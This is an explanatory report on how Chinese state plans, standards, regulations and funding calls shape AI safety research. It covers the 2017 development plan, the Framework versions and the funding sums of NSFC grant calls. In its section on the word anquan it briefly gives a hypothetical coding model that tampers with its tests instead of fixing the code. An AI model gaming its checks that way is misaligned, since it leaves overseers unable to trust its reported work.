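# Chinese government frameworks that set AI safety research directions

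## The bodies that issue these documents and what the documents bind

AI safety research is technical work on keeping AI systems from doing harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The Chinese state strongly influences which parts of that work get done by publishing development plans, funding universities and laboratories, writing technical standards and regulating companies that offer AI services. Since 2024 it has also had the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), a guidance document that sorts the dangers of AI into types and pairs them with technical countermeasures. The current version, 3.0, was released on 14 September 2026.

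Several bodies write these documents, and no single ministry runs the whole effort. The bodies have different jobs and sometimes competing ambitions. The consequences of ignoring a document also vary.

### Who stands where

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party sets the general direction, partly through its own documents. Under it, the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the plans with the widest reach, including the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 (the 2017 Plan), and leaves ministries and provinces to work out the details.

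The Ministry of Science and Technology led work on the 2017 Plan. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the ministry setting up advisory committees and directing resources to basic research and applications. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, which is closely linked to the ministry, is the state's main source of grants for basic research. Most of its grants go to university scientists, and it has no regulatory role.

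The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began as an internet content regulator and had only a marginal role in AI policy in 2017. Its role grew after 2020, by which time recommendation algorithms were choosing the news and entertainment of hundreds of millions of people. The party saw this as a threat to its control of information, and the CAC wrote the first binding AI rules in response. This history largely explains why so much of the text in Chinese AI safety documents concerns political content.

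The Framework comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which drafts standards. TC260 formally belongs to the national standards body, according to the think tank IAPS in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, but it takes guidance from the CAC for its work on AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count it as an organisation under the CAC. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a data and technology centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from the state news site 新华网 (Xinhuanet). The acknowledgments of version 2.0 included Alibaba and Huawei, so some of the firms that would have to carry out the countermeasures also helped to write them.

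The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology houses the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests AI models. CAICT plays a leading part in the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body. The ministry also writes standards for its own sector. In March 2026 it asked for comment on plans for 121 of them, according to the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, on the page of *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). One of the planned standards covers the safe use of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

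The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, was the second of seven agencies to sign the 2023 regulation on generative AI, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan read the order of signatures as a measure of influence, and see the commission as a counterweight that pulls AI policy towards growth. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions formed in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

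### Five kinds of document

| Kind | Usual issuer | Who must obey | How it can steer research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development plan | State Council | Ministries and local governments, as a political duty | Sets goals that attract money, posts and projects |
| Funding call | Natural Science Foundation, science ministry | Only researchers who accept the grant | Names a problem and pays for work on it |
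| Non-binding framework | TC260 | Nobody | Names risks and remedies that funders and standards writers may take up |
| Technical standard | National standards body, ministries | Everyone in the market if mandatory; nobody, formally, if recommended | Fixes what developers measure, and so which tests they need |
| Binding regulation | CAC, with other agencies | The companies it covers | Creates demand for tools that help companies comply |

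Officials put a plan into effect. After 2017, provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and used subsidies to compete for companies, and the state's existing venture capital funds shifted towards AI. The plan's targets did not legally bind companies. Funding calls affect scientists more directly than the plan does, because they specify the research problem, the budget and who may apply. Until a safety topic appears in a call, it remains only an intention, even if plans have mentioned it for years.

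The Framework is guidance, so a company that ignored it would commit no offence. Sheehan and Singer say it is "not a binding regulatory document", and the law firm Haynes Boone, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, also describes it as non-binding. Its influence depends on how others use it. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to put the Framework into practice, and by that autumn some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. The American standards agency NIST has a similar voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding tools much faster. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, also sees a bureaucratic motive, since yearly updates through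 TC260 keep the CAC influential.

Whether a standard is binding depends on whether it is mandatory or recommended. The Standardization Law (*中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017), passed by the standing committee of China's legislature (全国人大常委会), reserves mandatory national standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, the environment and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of a mandatory standard, and offenders face penalties that can extend to criminal prosecution. The state only "encourages" the use of recommended standards. SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, a guide from a European project that follows Chinese standards, counted 2,111 mandatory national standards and 36,877 recommended ones at the end of 2019.

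Recommended standards can still bind companies, however. Companies must by law publish which standards they follow, and they are liable in civil court if their products fall short of those standards. Regulators can also use recommended standards in their own assessments. The clearest case is the standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from the research centre CSET, traces it from a TC260 technical document in February 2024 to a draft national standard that May and a final version in April 2025. The final version is formally only recommended. But any model legally launched in China must first go through a filing with the CAC and pass its standards, according to the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese political language and media. A developer who wants to open a chatbot to the public therefore has little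 choice but to comply. Still, CSET finds it unclear how far companies rushing to release models will heed the standards. The filing requirement at least lets the CAC check models before launch, but the CAC has much less control over a model that a laboratory only studies in-house.

Regulations are binding, but not every clause is enforceable. One of the CAC's early rules told platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan judge too vague to enforce. Drafts can also change before they take effect. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers of generative AI to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars objected in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final text in July was softer, which shows that technical feasibility does influence the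 rules.

Matt Sheehan told the newsletter AI Proem, after version 2.0 of the Framework came out, that talk of extreme risks had grown a lot but that concrete binding safeguards had not appeared (*Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*). The revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but the newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the clause introduced no new legal requirements.

### One word for safety and security

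The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both security, meaning protection from attack, and safety, meaning freedom from accidental harm. It applies when an attacker tricks a hospital's chatbot into printing patient records, which English speakers call a security failure. It also applies when a coding model trained to pass tests learns to tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. English speakers call that a safety problem, because no attacker is involved and the model is pursuing the wrong goal.

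Translators have to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security", and the choice changes what English readers expect. "AI safety", at least in Washington, suggests concern about very powerful systems and catastrophe, while "AI security" suggests hackers or the interests of the state. TC260 called its own English text the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but Haynes Boone's title for the same document uses "Security" instead. Version 1.0 has material on both subjects, though a reader who saw only TC260's title might think China had promised to guard against runaway AI, and one who saw only Haynes Boone's might expect advice on protecting servers.

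Older translations show the same difficulty with *anquan*. In 2019 Stanford's DigiChina project published excerpts from a Chinese think tank's paper under the title *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)*. The excerpts cover Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English readers would consider safety topics. The title of the draft standard on generative AI contains *anquan* twice, and CSET's translators used "security" once and "safety" once in *Cybersecurity Technology - Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. "Cybersecurity" is straightforward, since it is the usual translation of *wangluo anquan* ("network *anquan*"). "Safety" is more likely to mislead, because the draft deals mainly with stopping models from producing material the party objects to, including criticism of its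 monopoly on power.

Content security is a further sense of *anquan*, and for years it was the dominant one in AI policy. Sheehan told the China Media Project that when the party used to talk about *anquan* and AI, it mostly meant ideology, political stability and content. He saw the usage moving towards the Western sense in 2024. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, is warier of that reading. In December 2024 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses the single word *anquan* where the English text has "safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Colville points out that ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to the generative AI standard, which puts violations of "core socialist values" first in its list of risks.

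The surrounding text usually shows whether "safety" or "security" is meant. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, examines a clause from the party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy. The official English version calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more literal version, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", sounds much more like a plan for regulation. If "security" replaced "safety", either version could be read as a measure against hackers. But the clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on public safety that also covers disaster relief, while generative AI content has a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind. That is a reasonable inference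 from the clause's placement, but the placement doesn't show which threats the party meant.

### Technical terms

Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out why it produces a given output. A model is robust if it keeps behaving properly when the input is strange or hostile. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. An AI agent takes a goal and carries out the steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

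### The main documents, 2017 to September 2026

- July 2017: the State Council issues the 2017 Plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.
- September 2021: the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance publishes ethical norms, a form of soft law, which include keeping AI under human control.
- March 2022: the CAC's regulation on recommendation algorithms, the first binding AI rule, takes effect.
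- January 2023: its regulation on "deep synthesis", or deepfakes, follows.
- July 2023: the CAC and six other agencies issue the Interim Measures for generative AI services, also binding.
- October 2023: Xi Jinping presents the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of diplomatic principles.
- February 2024: TC260 publishes its technical document on basic safety requirements for generative AI.
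- July 2024: the Third Plenum calls for oversight of AI safety.
- 9 September 2024: TC260 releases version 1.0 of the Framework.
- January 2025: TC260 publishes its draft system of AI safety standards.
- March 2025: regulators adopt binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force from that September.
- April 2025: the standards authorities finalise the national standard on generative AI services, in force from that November.
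- July 2025: China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai.
- August 2025: the State Council issues its "AI Plus" opinions on spreading AI through the economy.
- September 2025: version 2.0 of the Framework.
- 14 September 2026: version 3.0 of the Framework.

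## "Safe and controllable" AI in the 2017 development plan and its 2025 targets

The 2017 Plan is above all a programme for science and industry. The State Council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The small part of the text on safety includes dated targets and the phrase "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*, 安全可控), which Chinese officials still use for the kind of AI they want. The main English version, DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* (2017), was translated by four specialists and is mostly reliable, though it drops or blurs a few words on ethics.

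### The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council divided the work into three stages and gave each an item on law and ethics. Only the 2025 stage has a separate item on safety.

| By | Chinese wording | In English |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 部分领域的人工智能伦理规范和政策法规初步建立 | AI ethical norms, policies and regulations initially in place in some areas |
| 2025 | 初步建立人工智能法律法规、伦理规范和政策体系 | Initially establish a system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies |
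| 2025 | 形成人工智能安全评估和管控能力 | Form a capability for AI safety assessment and control |
| 2030 | 建成更加完善的人工智能法律法规、伦理规范和政策体系 | Complete a more developed system of AI laws and regulations, ethical norms and policies |

In the 2025 targets, the word "initially" (初步) modifies the laws, norms and policies, so an incomplete first set would be enough. It does not modify the capability for assessment and control, which was supposed to exist by then. The word for "control" in that item, *guankong* (管控), usually refers to control by an authority and seldom to the steering of a machine. The Plan gives no way to measure any of these items. Its industry target for 2025 is a sum of money, but its safety target does not specify which systems to test or what standard the tests should reach.

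If "regulations" means binding rules on AI, the 2020 stage ran late, since the first such rule took effect only in 2022.

### What "controllable" means in the Plan

The Plan does not define "safe and controllable". *Kekong* means "able to be controlled", which leaves open who controls what. It could mean that people can direct and stop an AI system, that the state can supervise the technology, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers who might cut it off.

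The word occurs three times in the Chinese text. The opening survey sets the aim of "safe, reliable, and controllable development" of AI, in DigiChina's translation. A passage on overall strategy has China leading in theory, holding the high ground in technology and keeping applications safe and controllable. The chapter on supervision has the state regulating the development of AI so that it stays within safe and controllable bounds. (The translators chose "secure" for *anquan* in the last two passages and "safe" in the first.)

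State supervision is the best reading of "controllable" in these passages. The first and last refer to controlling the development of AI, a national process, rather than a machine. The last passage appears among instructions on risk monitoring, oversight and penalties, and its verb, *guizhi* (规制), means "to regulate". The same sentence directs officials to watch AI's effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term, which have little to do with a system ignoring its operator.

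The evidence that "controllable" meant under human direction is weaker. The passage on applications can be read that way, because a controllable self-driving car is naturally one that its driver can control. The Plan also promotes research on "human in the loop" systems, in which a person takes part in the machine's decisions, but the State Council wanted those systems for their performance, with learning and thinking that would approach or exceed the human level. Other passages promote unmanned systems that coordinate and decide for themselves. The Plan never requires that an operator be able to interrupt a system or switch it off. Officials made this meaning explicit later. The ethical norms of 2021 included human control, and AI Safety in China reported that in September 2025 a vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the UN Security Council that AI should be safe and controllable and remain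 under human control at all times.

The Plan aims for independence from foreign suppliers, though the State Council did not use the Chinese industrial policy phrase for this, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "home-grown and controllable". In the opening survey, the State Council acknowledges large gaps with developed countries in core algorithms, high-end chips, key equipment and software. A later passage calls for a home-grown (自主) technology platform for self-driving cars, but the Plan also encourages foreign companies to open AI research centres in China.

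The research needed depends on what "controllable" means. If it means that the state can supervise AI, the work is on monitoring, testing and ways to trace who is responsible for a fault. Keeping a system under its operator's direction would require research on how people can interrupt and correct it, which the Plan barely covers.

### Research tasks and administrative tasks

The Plan's research agenda is in a chapter of "focus tasks", where boxes list eight basic theories and eight key technologies. None of the sixteen is a safety topic, but advanced machine learning includes goals that can help safety, which the State Council presented as ways to make AI better. Researchers are to aim for systems with high explainability (可解释性) and strong generalisation, the ability to cope with cases unlike the training data. The same heading covers decisions under uncertainty and learning methods that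 protect privacy.

One of the five technical platforms in the same chapter is devoted to safety. Its builders were to produce models for testing and evaluating the safety of algorithms and AI platforms, along with tools for running the tests. The chapter also calls for work on the basic theory of AI law and ethics, which DigiChina translated only as "legal principles".

The remaining provisions are in a chapter on "guarantee measures", which also covers tax breaks and job training. Paragraphs in that chapter often cover both research and administration.

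| Subject | Work for researchers | Work for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Develop systematic test methods and indicators for complexity, risk, uncertainty and explainability | Build a test platform that serves several fields; promote safety certification |
| Early warning | Forecast and track the technology; study its effects on national security and secrecy | Set up a mechanism for monitoring and early warning |
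| Cybersecurity | Develop security technology for AI | Strengthen the protection of products and systems |
| Ethics | Study the behaviour of AI; devise a layered structure for ethical judgement | Write a code of conduct for the people who design AI products |
| Design and use | Study civil and criminal liability | Hold designers to account, supervise use, and punish abuse of data and breaches of privacy |

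The testing provision gives researchers the most definite task, because it treats explainability as something to measure as well as a goal. The provision on design and use is the most ambitious administrative one, covering every stage from algorithm design through product development to use. China's later rules cover much less. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, two Chinese legal scholars who led the drafting of unofficial model AI laws, described those rules with industry co-authors in *Science* in 2025. According to AI Safety in China's summary of the article, the rules concentrate on companies that provide AI services and exempt scientific research and the open release of models.

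The Plan put the science ministry in charge of the big research projects but named no regulator to carry out the supervision chapter. One phrase in the Plan, "robot alienation" (机器人异化), hints at machines escaping human control. It appears in a sentence on international cooperation, as a shared global problem that needs more study. Neither the research boxes nor the 2025 targets include anything similar.

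### Laws and regulations: partly met

By the end of 2025 China had binding national rules on several uses of AI, but no general AI law. The target did not strictly require one, since a "system" of laws can consist of many pieces. But its term *falü fagui* (法律法规) refers to statutes from the legislature and regulations from the State Council or local legislatures. The CAC's rules rank below both, so this first set of rules included little at the level the term implies.

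Those rules came only partly from the Plan. Under the Plan, officials were to begin with safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, but the CAC began with recommendation algorithms and moved on to generative AI after ChatGPT appeared.

ChatGPT is also part of the reason China has no general AI law. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders were alarmed at having fallen behind American companies, so they put off a comprehensive law and made small changes to existing rules instead. Meanwhile, scholars circulated their own drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, an unofficial draft by Zhang and Yang, sets out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse of AI. It would also let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

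Comprehensive AI legislation returned to the official agenda in 2026, when the State Council included faster work on it in its plans for the year, according to the regulatory news service MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. The legislature was more cautious. In March its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised only to step up research on the subject, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). A vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, also spoke of faster research on such a law, according to the news site Huanqiu. On 4 November 2026 the business magazine Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Two days later the legislature closed a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption and the Antarctic and ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law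 against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the session's results.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

Article 20 of the revised Cybersecurity Law, adopted on 28 October 2025, is the closest the legislature has come to a statute on AI safety. It commits the state to supporting basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and to building up training data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and assessment, and "security supervision" (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). A second paragraph supports using AI to strengthen cybersecurity, but the rest of the article reads much like a summary of the 2017 Plan.

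The clause was added after the first review of the draft amendment, when some legislators, local authorities and members of the public asked for a response to the rapid growth of AI, according to a legislative committee report translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The committee proposed the clause in a report dated four days before the vote. The committee's version ended with the "healthy development" of AI, and the adopted text also promotes AI's application.

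Article 20 imposes duties only on the state, so companies that develop or provide AI cannot violate it. It is in a chapter on "support and promotion", and none of the penalty provisions in the amending decision mentions it. The same amendment raised the top fine for operators of critical infrastructure from 1 million to 10 million yuan, as the Library of Congress notes in *China* (2026), but that fine is for ordinary cybersecurity failures.

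The value of the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause lies in what regulators may build on it. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) links the amendment to a shift towards rules for particular sectors, and AI Safety in China also interprets it as part of a strategy of adding AI provisions to existing laws instead of writing a separate one. The clause does little for the 2025 target because it took effect on 1 January 2026.

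### Ethical norms and policies: met

China met the target for ethical norms with its 2021 norms, because the target required only a first set. The existence of these norms does not show whether developers follow them. Article 20 lists improving ethical norms among the state's tasks, which suggests that legislators did not think the work was complete.

China also met the target for policies. By the end of 2025, the government had issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, the "AI Plus" opinions and many local AI strategies. Almost any active government would have met this target, because it required only the beginnings of a policy system and did not specify what the policies should contain.

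### Safety assessment: partly met

By the end of 2025, China could assess AI systems, most clearly for political content. According to Singer and Sheehan, specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on how often the models gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. Generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. CAICT was also testing models, and CnAISDA and the national standard on generative AI services were both in place. The Plan had set the first AI standards as a goal for 2020 and did not list them again for 2025, but assessors need them. The number of standards kept growing after the 2025 deadline, and China Daily reported nearly 200 key standards in August 2026 (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

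The evidence is weaker for other dangers. In September 2025 TC260 released guidelines on AI emergencies, which sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks and grade them on four levels. The top level includes AI misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security, and the next includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guidelines and none to loss of control, though it said the procedures could later be used for such cases. The Plan's target was a capability to assess AI safety in general, so good tests of political content meet only part of it.

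### Control: not testable

The CAC can exercise control by keeping a chatbot from opening to the public, and the state can also pressure a company directly. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials screened investors who wanted to meet the leaders of DeepSeek, the company behind one of China's strongest models, and that some of its employees handed in their passports. However, power over a company and its staff is different from power over a model, especially once the company has published the weights. The Plan does not specify which systems the state should be able to control, or in what circumstances, so nobody can check whether China had reached the target by the end of 2025.

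## What later state plans and research funders ask for

Since 2024 China's leaders have referred to AI safety more often and in more detail, but they mostly give tasks to officials. Research funders set the research tasks, and they have paid for some work on alignment and evaluation. The sums are small, especially compared with what the same funders offer for using AI in scientific discovery.

### Safety in the plans of 2024 to 2026

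| Document | Operative words | Research task |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | None |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" | None named, though monitoring needs tests |
| "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Guard against "black box, hallucination and algorithmic discrimination" (黑箱、幻觉、算法歧视) | Names technical problems but no project |
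| Party recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Improve "laws and regulations, policies and systems, application norms and ethical guidelines" | None |

The Third Plenum's line on AI safety was first taken up in planning for public security and disasters. In February 2025 the Politburo, the party's 24 top officials, classed AI risks under public security, alongside food and drug safety. A revised national emergency plan released that month lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter issue from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reports both steps. In March the National Development and Reform Commission wrote for the first time of "integrating safety and ethics into AI R&D and applications". That phrase relates more directly to research than anything in the Third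 Plenum decision, but Concordia AI thought its practical effect uncertain.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for the monitoring, warning and response systems in the table. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* rates this as one of the most specific treatments of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document. Such systems would need new tests and indicators, so Xi's call could lead to research, but he did not say what researchers should study.

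The State Council reused Xi's three systems in its "AI Plus" opinions that August. It also named three faults in models, which were opacity, hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) and discrimination. Interpretability researchers work on opacity. However, the State Council presented all three faults as risks to manage, and it listed faster scientific discovery first among the uses of AI it wanted to promote. In October, party leaders used another of Xi's April phrases, on laws, policies, norms and ethics, in their recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030).

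### From a plan to a grant

Researchers get funding through a series of narrower documents. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技部关于发布科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南的通知* (2021) describes this process for the 2017 Plan. The ministry turned the Plan into an implementation scheme for a national AI project, then used the scheme to write a guide each year with research tasks and targets. Teams had at least 50 days to submit an outline of about 3,000 characters, and a full application followed. A team had to bid for a whole task and accept every target in it, including any on safety.

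The Ministry of Science and Technology planned to spend 560 million yuan on 22 tasks under its 2020 project guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*. It offered 534 million for 21 tasks in the 2021 guide and 472 million for 16 in the 2022 guide. The 2022 tasks included a study of legislation for trustworthy AI, and AI for science was one of that year's five technical directions.

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) lets scientists propose their own subjects for its general grants, but it also publishes special calls with fixed topics. Two of these calls have named AI alignment.

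### The 2023 call on generative AI

In December 2023 NSFC announced a special call for basic research on generative AI. NSFC's guide to the call lists six topics:

1. How abilities such as step-by-step reasoning emerge in generative models.
2. More efficient neural network architectures.
3. Efficient ways to train and run large models.
4. Strategies for aligning large models with human values and safety.
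5. Automatic evaluation of what models produce.
6. Models for particular industries and professions.

NSFC planned to fund six projects at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each, for one year from March 2024. The fourth topic covers alignment methods that generalise well, withstand attack and stay stable in training. Researchers were to make models less harmful and more useful. The topic does not cover models that hide their aims or resist correction. The fifth topic also addresses safety, as it includes harmlessness among the qualities to measure, along with factual accuracy, logic and instruction following.

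Applicants needed a senior professional title, experience of basic research and a post at an institution registered with NSFC (a "host institution"). Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students could not apply. Applications were open from 18 to 22 January 2024. University grant offices passed the call on to their staff. Hong Kong Baptist University, for example, invited its academics to apply through its research institute in Shenzhen and set an internal deadline of 12 January. Each applicant chose one of the six topics, wrote it at the top of the application and designed the project and budget.

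The whole call was worth 3 million yuan, at most a small beginning for state safety funding. If NSFC chose one project per topic and divided the money evenly, alignment received 500,000 yuan, but the guide did not promise an even split. Soon after the announcement, the magazine Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, and asked whether the new programme marked a shift.

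### The larger call of late 2024

A year later, NSFC's information science department offered more than ten times as much, 35 million yuan in all. It planned to fund 10 to 15 projects on "frontier exploration" in data science and AI, which would run for 2025 and 2026 and receive an average of 2 to 3 million yuan each. In its guide, NSFC lists incomplete rules on governance and safety among the weaknesses of Chinese AI, and three of the guide's twelve topics address the subject.

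The first topic is the evaluation of AI agents. Researchers were to study, and develop ways to measure, the security and privacy risks that arise when a single agent perceives and plans and when several agents cooperate. Another topic covers safety alignment, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), the detection of AI-generated content, and fairness testing.

Much of the remaining topic, "theory of intrinsic safety and controllability", concerns watermarks and "fingerprints" that let a developer prove ownership of a model. The topic also includes work on keeping models under human direction, as the title suggests, such as finding out why models are fragile, and detecting and correcting abnormal behaviour. NSFC did not require a team to cover everything under its topic, so a project on copyright protection could qualify without studying control.

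An even split of the 35 million yuan would give the three safety topics 8.75 million in total, and alignment alone would get less. NSFC also asked applicants to describe tests on Chinese-made hardware and software and plans to publish their models and algorithms, so the call served industrial policy as well as safety.

### Explainable and generalizable AI

NSFC had dedicated funding for explainability before either call, through a major research programme on "explainable and generalizable next-generation AI methods". The programme's stated problems are that deep learning is fragile, hard to explain and dependent on large amounts of data, all of which matter for safety. But NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) already gave prominence to medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics, and the later guides have a similar emphasis.

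NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) includes topics that could help safety researchers, such as the theory of why large models acquire new abilities and the use of formal logic to make their reasoning more reliable. Elsewhere, "explainable" describes models used as scientific tools, such as those that help chemists understand a network of reactions or doctors diagnose a rare disease. Following such a model's reasoning can teach a chemist about catalysts, but perhaps little about whether a general-purpose chatbot is deceiving its users.

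NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026) lists eleven topics, seven of them in science, medicine or engineering, including the design of fusion reactors and aircraft engines. None is on alignment. The closest are a project on how neural networks develop during training, including why they come to favour memorising or reasoning, and one on models of the physical world that includes safe decision-making for robots. In spring 2026 Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, analysed an NSFC call. University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) summarises her findings that many projects apply generative AI to fields such as fusion and biomanufacturing, and that each receives a modest sum as part of a systematic effort.

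### The sums beside AI for scientific discovery

| Programme and year | Planned projects | Planned state money (yuan) | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC, generative AI, 2023 | 6 | 3 million | 1 of 6 topics on alignment, 1 on evaluation |
| NSFC, data science and AI, 2024 | 10–15 | 35 million | 3 of 12 topics |
| NSFC, explainable AI, 2025 | About 24 | 48–60 million | Theory of models; no alignment topic |
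| NSFC, explainable AI, 2026 | About 9 | 22–30 million | Theory of models; no alignment topic |
| National AI major programme, first public batch, 2026 | Up to 43 | Not stated | 3 projects on hallucination and trustworthiness |

(The totals for explainable AI are the planned number of projects multiplied by the planned sum for each.)

A single large project in the 2025 explainable AI programme, such as the one on structural materials, could receive 8 to 12 million yuan. The three safety topics in the 2024 call would receive about that much combined if its funding were split evenly among all topics. Another NSFC special call in 2025, for AI in materials science, covered agents that read papers and design materials by themselves (*2025年度国家自然科学基金专项项目“材料科学模型驱动基础理论创新与前沿材料发现新方法”申请指南*, 2025).

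The national AI major programme focuses even more on science. All six tasks in *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (Office of the National Science and Technology Major Program on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence, 2026) serve scientific discovery. Up to 18 projects will build AI agents that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results. Each must reach a 95% success rate on its main tasks, attract 30,000 users and contribute to five scientific breakthroughs. The agents must also run "safely", but the guide sets no safety target.

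Three competing projects under the same programme will build tools against hallucination in scientific work. They must catch at least 90% of false citations, lower the average hallucination rate by at least 15%, and detect and repair at least ten new kinds of security risk. The task's title includes "alignment", which here means agreement with scientific mechanisms, such as the right direction of cause and effect, so a model could meet this requirement and still help someone make a weapon.

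The focus on science also creates safety problems. Goodrich (2026) warns in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* that both China and the United States must deal with the consequences as AI moves from assisting research to driving it.

Older kinds of *anquan* research have attracted far more money than alignment. The Ministry of Science and Technology planned 15 projects worth 255 million yuan in its *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), the guide to a programme on governing cyberspace. The programme's four fields were internet infrastructure, data security, harmful online activity and content, and the security of new technologies. Its planned funding was seven times that of the whole 2024 call, though some of the work may have covered AI.

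### What the public data leave out

China has no public total for its spending on AI safety research. Adding up the funding calls would not produce one, because calls list the amounts funders plan to spend on each topic, not how the winning teams use the money, and some of the funding under "safety" headings pays for watermarks.

The calls also leave out other possible sources of money for AI safety research. NSFC has a 2026 budget of 41.86 billion yuan, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026) reports that it will fund more than 69,560 projects this year. If one in a thousand of those dealt with AI safety, there would be about 70, several times as many as in the 2023 and 2024 special calls combined. Provinces also fund research. The Fujian Department of Science and Technology's *福建省科学技术厅关于组织申报2025年度人工智能产业发展科技专项的通知*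 (2025) offered 2 million yuan for a data security project that included finding weaknesses in AI models, and 6 million for two projects on deploying large models at low cost. State-backed laboratories and companies can also pay for safety work from their own budgets.

Outsiders cannot easily read some calls. The science ministry marked its 2022 AI guide as visible only to registered users. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) likewise told staff to log in or write to the grants office for the full guide. The major programme's office labelled its 2026 tasks the first batch of "public" projects, which suggests that others are closed. The programme's aims include national defence, so closed projects would not be surprising, and they might well include safety or security work.

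The share that reaches independent groups is also unknown. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figure in either research or donation data. Chinese charities received 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research in 2023, but the statistics do not list AI safety separately. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers had "basically no money".

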